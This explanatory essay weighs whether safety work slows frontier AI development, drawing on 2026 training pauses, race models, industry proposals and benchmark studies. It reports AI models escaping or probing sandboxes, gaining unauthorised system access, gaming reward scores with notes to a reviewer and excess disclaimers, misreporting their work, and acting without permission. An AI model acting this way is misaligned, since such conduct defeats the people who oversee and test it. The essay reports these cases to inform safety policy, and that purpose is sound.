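OpenAI spent six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Outside testers had access to o1-preview, a reasoning model released in September 2024, from early August to mid-September, according to OpenAI's o1 system card (a report on the model's tests and safeguards). Their access to the full o1, released that December, began in October. Both times they tested versions from several stages of training, so testing overlapped with development and did not add its full length to the schedule.

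By April 2025, news reports said OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* quotes the reply of Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of the company's preparedness work, that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Automation can fit more tests into less time, but experts looking for an unfamiliar danger still need time to try things, so a shorter review may miss more even if it includes more tests.

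Extra safety tests can delay a release by only a few days. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost ready for release when Anthropic's safety staff worried that it might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests even though rivals were about to release models of their own. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that he described the decision as painful. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, which nobody could have known without the tests. The company then released it.

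The longest wait came in 2026. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos, its most capable model, from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post about Anthropic's announcements, quotes the remark. Holding back a leading product for four months delays sales, but it need not delay research by as much, because a developer can use an unreleased model in its own work.

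Anthropic will now also wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety, and nobody outside checks.

OpenAI has added steps before release and during training, including the *safety case*, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system or training run is safe enough to go ahead. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). It calls full safety cases, of the kind other safety-critical industries use, an "aspirational north star".

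The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* would take up staff time and computing. Developers following them would review training data by hand and with AI agents, keep records that agents cannot alter, and attack their own training systems to find weaknesses. They would also use live monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

OpenAI acknowledges that safety work slows it down. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* reports a mid-September post in which Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that development should go more slowly than it could, because evaluations, monitoring and safety cases take time and resources. He was defending *pacing*, or deliberately slowing capability gains, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. "Pacing will be well worth this cost,"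 he added. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that safety cases and stricter evidence requirements "slow the pace of model releases". The company did not say by how many days.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed major work several times for safety reasons. The table lists the main cases except the Mythos delay.

| Developer | Work affected | When | Length |
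|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning of Mythos Preview | February | 3 days of training discarded |
| Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | April | About a month |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After the July attack | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Longer than 2 weeks |
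| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Release cancelled |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least 6 weeks |

These lengths can't simply be added up, because in most cases other research continued.

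After the July attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each workload before letting it resume. The two-week halt to reinforcement learning gave engineers time to strengthen the sandboxes (isolated environments) where models train. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

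OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the engineers' time and the value of the postponed training.

Another delay overlapped with this one. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without human guidance. It paused some work on the model, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had told the US government it planned to delay the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says that on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, the company restarted the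 large run it had paused. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. OpenAI released Astra in September.

OpenAI had also suspended internal use of a different model, built to work on a task for long periods. In a July post, OpenAI said that when this model ran into a restriction, it often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox.

The September pause began after a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, dates this to 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and repaired the weaknesses they found.

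OpenAI decided in the same month not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor to Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base, so it may lose the later training and the sales but keep the expensive pretraining.

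In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its scores. The model addressed notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added excessive disclaimers to score well on a reward for honesty. The company went back to a version from three days earlier and corrected the training environments, which are the tasks and scoring rules used to train the model.

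By spring, Anthropic's staff were producing new environments faster than they could check them. For about a month, the company froze all changes to the environments in use while it rebuilt the system that ran them. It found problems in more than 10% of them, including broken tasks and scoring rules that a model could exploit, and reinstated the faulty ones only after repairing them.

Anthropic paused some testing and training in August after disclosing that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended the riskier training environments until it had built a monitor for them. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed manual review.

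In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. He called a six-week delay "substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

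Outsiders have little way to check these dates. On 19 August, Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause, but twelve days later the company revealed that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for November's pretraining, though the blog's author accepts that the company moved something. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the same document, it warned investors that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors.

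### Delays from safety work and delays from failures

Anyone citing these pauses as evidence for the overhead argument has to decide which ones to attribute to safety work. The November delay is the clearest case, because Anthropic chose a higher standard and waited to meet it. The extra tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the hold on some Astra work also count, since in both cases the developer stopped because of what its model might be able to do.

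The two-week halt at OpenAI had a different cause. Based on later tests, OpenAI says it believes the safeguards already used in its public products would have prevented the July attack. It had concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. If OpenAI is right, most of the halt resulted from not applying protection it already knew how to provide. Nobody independent has confirmed the claim, but OpenAI has little to gain from admitting that it left a working safeguard unused.

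Preventing the attack might not have saved OpenAI time. By the earlier estimate, monitoring a quarter of its research computing would put it about 11 days behind, and monitoring all of it about 41 days. A 14-day halt to only part of the research is in the same range, so OpenAI may have lost little time by waiting to introduce monitoring. But it introduced monitoring after the attack anyway, so it had delays from both the halt and the monitoring. The comparison also leaves out the harm to Hugging Face.

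The September pause is harder to classify. Earlier checks might have caught the configuration error, but it remained after weeks of work on exactly that problem. OpenAI's agents then found previously unknown flaws in software that many companies use, including Brotli, a common compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). More safety work would probably have made an escape less likely but could not have ruled one out, so a developer that trains models with these abilities should expect some interruptions however careful it is.

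The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra revealed a fault that the model already had. Without them, OpenAI would have released a product that misreported its actions and exceeded its instructions. Altman described the decision not to release the model as normal business, because it would not have been good for users. On that view, the model is a failed product, like a car that a manufacturer scraps after a crash test, and only the testing counts as overhead.

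Anthropic's freeze in April resulted largely from earlier haste. The company blames messy code that had built up over time and a review process that could not keep pace with production. In the August case, the company says it had relied mainly on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but usually reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

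To test what neglected environments can do, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that its reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it would give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a scoring program. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. Real training mixes flawed environments with many sound ones, so the experiment exaggerates the danger. But it supports the company's belief that checking environments prevents some incidents and some of the pauses that follow them.

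None of this shows how much faster either company would have moved without safety work. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its speed came after the April freeze and the August pause, so those interruptions did not stop it from accelerating, though it might have accelerated more without them. If a pause stopped all progress, Anthropic would lose about as much capability progress in six weeks at the new speed as in twelve weeks at the old one.

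The developers treat the loss as real. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the whole industry should have to show adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they gave the competitive disadvantage of their September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a company be cautious without losing ground to its rivals.

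## Why competition makes developers avoid the cost

OpenAI's complaint that its September pause put it at a disadvantage illustrates the third premise of the overhead argument, that a developer who devotes resources to safety falls behind rivals who do not. If that is right, a developer may skip even precautions it considers worthwhile. Researchers have built mathematical models of races between developers, which show what the premise depends on.

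### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

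A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's *enmity*, or how much it minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and both know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so its expected value from winning is about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as:

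*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

At an enmity of 0.5, for example, the follower would have to go below 0.2 to beat a leader at 0.4. Winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.2 to the follower, while losing would be worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it stays behind.

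In all three cases, the leader wins and is also the more careful of the two teams, so the model doesn't support the claim that careful teams always lose. In the model, competition limits how careful the winner can be, most of all when the lead is small and the teams dread each other's success.

The model is highly simplified, with a race that happens in a single step and a disaster that is equally bad for every team. In *To regulate or not* (2019), development takes many rounds, and the more often a team skips precautions, the more likely it is to suffer a setback of its own. This gives teams a reason to be careful even if they care nothing about the public.

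### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are drawn at random from a range:

| Enmity | Range of capabilities | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
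| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about its position can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, so it has little reason to make one. When both teams know that the race is close, the leader has to cut a lot. A leader that knows it is far ahead can take every precaution, but on average the close races add more risk than the others remove.

In the model, teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. But when enmity is low and skill makes little difference, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own, as the second row of the table shows. The paper's summary is therefore too simple in stating that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities.

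This result concerns knowledge of *capabilities*, so it doesn't support the view that researchers should keep quiet about AI risk. Every team in the model already knows exactly how dangerous each level of safety is. A small change to the model shows what happens when teams don't know this.

Suppose the lead and the enmity are both 0.2, so that well-informed teams would reach complete safety, but both teams believe the danger is half what it really is. If the leader takes every precaution, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.8. The follower believes this would succeed 90% of the time, and the leader's success is worth only 0.8 to it, so it overtakes. The leader then cuts its own precautions, and the two teams keep cutting until the follower has none left and the leader's safety level is 0.2, where the real chance of disaster is 80%. Keeping quiet about risks would make teams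 more likely to underestimate the danger in this way.

Even secrecy about capabilities can obstruct the trust that teams need to reach an agreement, as Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

### When safety becomes cheaper

In the race between two teams, the more efficient classifiers and gentler training methods described earlier would ease the problem. If a unit of safety reduced a team's score by only half a unit, the same lead would allow twice as much safety. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 could reach a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

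But a team in that model has no use for extra performance once it is sure of winning. Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues later modelled developers who trade safety against performance and can put any resources they save into either. They found that reducing the resources needed for safety can lead developers to increase performance so much that the total risk rises.

Suppose a developer's risk of disaster, in percent, is the square of its speed, so that at speed 2 the risk is 4%. A new safety method halves the risk at every speed. If the developer stays at speed 2, the risk falls to 2%. If it speeds up to 3, the risk is half of 9%, or 4.5%, which is higher than the original 4%. A developer working alone might accept the extra risk in return for faster progress. In a race, its rivals can adopt the method and speed up too, so all of them may take more risk without any of them getting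 ahead of the others.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a paper by an economist, suggests that when developers respond to better safety research by speeding up, they usually lose only part of the benefit. In its model, three developers divide their computing among customers, safety research and capability research. If safety research became 25% more productive and nobody changed speed, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the developers respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing, so the risk falls only to 66%.

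Forcing every developer to use 25% of its computing for safety, instead of 5%, lowers the risk more, to 53.6%, even though the developers put all their remaining computing into capability research. No real company could do that for long, because it would have no computing left to serve paying customers. The developers in Gan's model can because their objective doesn't include revenue from customers, so the model probably exaggerates how much developers would speed up.

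### One careful developer or a rule for all

Gan mainly asks how much faster developers go when they race than when they follow a common rule. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at one developer destroys what all of them stand to gain. If no catastrophe happens, they compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning it.

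| Case | Computing used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

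The large differences come from what each developer counts when deciding whether to wait another month. Under a common rule, waiting postpones everyone's profits, a loss Gan puts at 0.25% a month, but nobody falls behind. Another month is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the *cumulative hazard*, the monthly danger added up over the period, by at least 0.0025. A racing developer counts only a third of the danger it causes, because the other two developers bear the rest, and waiting also lowers its chance of winning the prize. It waits only if the month reduces the hazard by about 0.083, 33 times as much.

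These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusted the prize for arriving early until racing developers chose to spend half their computing on capability research. The conclusion that the prize matters a great deal therefore follows largely from the assumed speed. The order of the calculation also affects the result. The prize accounts for 91% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule if Gan removes it before making developers count the whole danger, but 39% if Gan removes it afterward.

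The model is more useful for comparing a single careful developer with a rule. If only one developer adopts the common pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, if at all, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. A voluntary promise by all three to keep that pace would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also adjusted to their opponent's earlier choices. If real developers copy each other like this, one company's caution might spread as well as its recklessness. But the players in this simplified game had no customers, investors or regulators, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect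 than for its size.

### What Anthropic's policy shows

Anthropic has nearly written the race model into its own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, requires stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, and the company originally promised to pause if its safeguards could not keep up. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the unconditional promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

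This is good evidence that competition affects what a safety-minded company will promise, but weaker evidence about what it will do, because Anthropic later held back Mythos for months and postponed pretraining its next model. A company without a binding promise can still pause when it thinks the competitive risk is acceptable, though outsiders have less reason to count on it.

Anthropic also didn't visibly lose its position because of those delays. That September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race. But OpenAI had been interrupting its own work in the same months, so this doesn't show how Anthropic would have fared against a rival that never stopped.

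Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He reports a similar effect among customers and the media. The mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, but the evidence is his own account. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

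Amodei acknowledges a difficulty with the strategy. A company has more influence on others when it leads, but taking the lead also speeds up the field. In thezvi's view, Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races at once, towards better safety practices and towards superhuman AI, and even the best of those practices are far from adequate.

### The proposals of 2026

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies were saying that no company could slow down alone. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) quotes the letter's claim that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination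 to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both do, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. According to Axios, Altman said that week that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development.

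In September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, frontier developers would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, to check whether each company kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. This is consistent with the race model, because admitting evaluators reduces a developer's lead much less than slowing down does.

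Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" but later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would leave most of the race as it is, since a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

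Amodei's November essay turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists its main elements:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block a training run, a release or internal use.
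- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work.
- Regulators could stop the training or release of models that pass set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period allows a rare comparison between what a company will do alone and what it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants in law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the delay could grow. Diario TI reports that he calls his company's voluntary measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. The gap is what one would expect from a company that worries about being overtaken, though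 it may partly reflect a wish to try the idea on a small scale first.

Other critics think the plan asks too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Karpf accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. By November, Amodei had moved towards his critics on this and was arguing that self-regulation was not enough, because one company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

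### Whether common rules remove the handicap

A common rule, such as a shared waiting period, can remove the disadvantage. If one developer is 100 days ahead of another and both have to wait 60 days after reaching a certain level of capability, the follower narrows the gap to 40 days while the leader waits. The leader regains its 100-day lead when the follower has to wait as well.

This works only if the rule costs the competitors about the same. A small company would find it harder than a large one to pay for a monitoring team or an outside audit, which is a good reason to limit such rules to frontier developers, as Amodei proposes. The rule also has to be enforceable. In Gan's model, every developer gains by going faster than the common pace, so each has reason to cheat and to suspect the others of cheating.

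Embedded evaluators could reduce that suspicion, and Anthropic has begun working with them. According to thezvi, however, the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators can't confirm how fast a training run is going unless they can see it.

Companies also can't easily settle the matter among themselves. Amodei describes some forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and in need of government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to build less capable models could closely resemble an agreement to limit production.

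### Rivals abroad

A national rule does not slow companies in other countries, which is the most common objection to it in the United States. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei shares part of the worry and opposes a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

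If an American developer trained two much more capable models a year and observed the waiting period of 60 to 90 days after each, a Chinese rival that never waited could gain up to 120 to 180 days a year. The actual gain would be smaller, because the American company could continue its research with older models and use the new one for safety work. Even so, a lead of a few months would not last long under such a rule without some way of preserving it.

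Amodei's answer is to slow China by other means. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models better against theft, and stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of someone else's. He claims that developers could then coordinate their pacing without losing commercial advantage or the American lead. This is reasonable for commercial advantage among companies under the same rule, but keeping the national lead depends on whether the restrictions work and how large the lead is. thezvi believes it is larger than Amodei does, though neither gives a figure when making this point.

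The restrictions may also make an international agreement harder to reach. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". In the race model's terms, export controls widen the leader's lead but may also increase enmity. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the level of safety the leader can maintain falls from 1 to 0.5.

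Foreign competition is also a much weaker objection to some safety work than to the rest. By the earlier estimates, a light safeguard causes a one-time delay of a few days, and extensive monitoring causes one of up to about six weeks. A country with a lead of several months can use both and still be ahead. Competition is a serious reason to hesitate over repeated waiting periods or an open-ended pause, but it can't justify leaving out safeguards that cause only a short, one-time delay.

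### The White House accord

The US government has chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight.

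The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calling the accord "a significant positive step". One attraction for the companies is that their main American rivals have accepted the same duties, so in principle carrying them out puts none of the companies at a disadvantage.

The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so one company could commission a thorough audit and another a superficial one. It also has no penalties. A company that wants to save money or time can therefore do less than its rivals and still claim to comply.

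Administration officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they agreed. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will aim to have their board committees meet.

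Audits could make the race safer, particularly if they uncover gaps in monitoring like the one OpenAI had before the July attack. But the accord does not limit how fast companies develop their models. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from speeding up. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but they set no date.

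## The claim that safety work speeds AI up

Some people in the field think safety work speeds up AI development instead of slowing it. They argue that it makes models more useful, which attracts customers and investment and so brings powerful AI sooner. Some of them welcome the commercial benefit because it would give developers a profit motive to do safety work. Others think the speedup makes safety research dangerous.

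### How a safety method became a product method

The main example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which the scores that guide training reflect which answers people prefer.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, describes the method's origins in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He believed the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions by their likely consequences and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, since people can't always judge consequences and a model might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. He wanted to study solutions to these problems, but most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so he first had to show that it could work.

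His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real human feedback instead of simulating it. A 2017 prototype with language models didn't look promising enough to scale up, but a bigger team under Geoffrey Irving completed a first language project in 2019. Later work made the method good enough for products, and some of the team began using it in them. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT and then for ChatGPT. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

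### How much human feedback hastened progress

Christiano "wildly" guesses that his part in RLHF and early language model training sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

He gives several reasons for thinking the effect was small. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and other developers would have adopted human feedback once it mattered commercially. Safety researchers were also a small part of the field and weren't trying to accelerate it. He adds that if they had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to invest more abruptly. One commenter replied that it would be better if people then decided together not to rush. That would have required the kind of coordination that AI company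 employees were still asking governments to help build in 2026.

The main critic in the comments, whom Christiano calls Oliver, considered RLHF almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He said people would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

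They came closer to agreeing once Oliver explained that he was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Ten billion dollars would be an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release would make powerful AI arrive one to four weeks sooner. Oliver guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected much of the money to go directly into the most advanced systems. Oliver credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano would credit RLHF with much less, because he thought training on good sample conversations would have had a very similar effect.

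Two comparisons offer some evidence of how much RLHF mattered, but neither isolates its effect. The first is between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, trained to imitate highly rated answers, and its successor, text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed modest gains, but the models may also have differed in their pretraining data. The second involves Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved erratically when it appeared in early 2023. Oliver believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that the result was commercially unviable. Others in the comment thread replied that Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft had probably just trained it badly.

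Another commenter suggested that RLHF mainly makes a model's bad answers less frequent and does little to improve its good ones. Companies often decide whether to release a product based on how badly it can behave, so RLHF could matter commercially even if average quality barely improved. This would explain how Christiano could see modest gains in tests while Oliver saw a large effect on the market.

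Another objection was that RLHF research must have been useless for safety if others would have done it anyway. Christiano replied that doing something earlier has value, which has to be weighed against any harm from acceleration. But he conceded that the follow-up methods he had in mind, such as having AI systems debate each other for a human judge, needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Researchers could have studied other problems first.

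Nobody measured these effects, and the guesses range from a few days to a couple of months. Even the lowest guess contradicts the idea that safety research only slows AI down. But this method was unusually successful, so it provides little evidence about the effects of other safety methods.

### Telling safety from capability

RLHF makes models better at doing what people want, which is hard to distinguish from making them more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether the usual safety benchmarks can separate the two.

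They collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, and they used each model's score on it as its capability score.

Finally, they compared the order of the models by capability with their order on each safety test, using Spearman's rank correlation. With *n* models and no ties, it is:

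*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when they are opposite. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

In the results below, a higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
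|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Recognising moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Lack of stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −0.31 |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A test such as TruthfulQA therefore follows general ability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks have this problem.

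The way a test is scored can cause this correlation. The *Brier score* is a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, with lower scores being better. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and always reports 80% confidence, while another answers 95% correctly and always reports 95%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the first model scores 0.16 and the second about 0.05. The second looks better calibrated only because it is more accurate. When Ren and colleagues measured calibration error alone, the correlation with accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.20.

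Later studies find that the relationship between safety and capability depends heavily on the kind of safety. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other tests of the same kind. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusal tests were an exception, and models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

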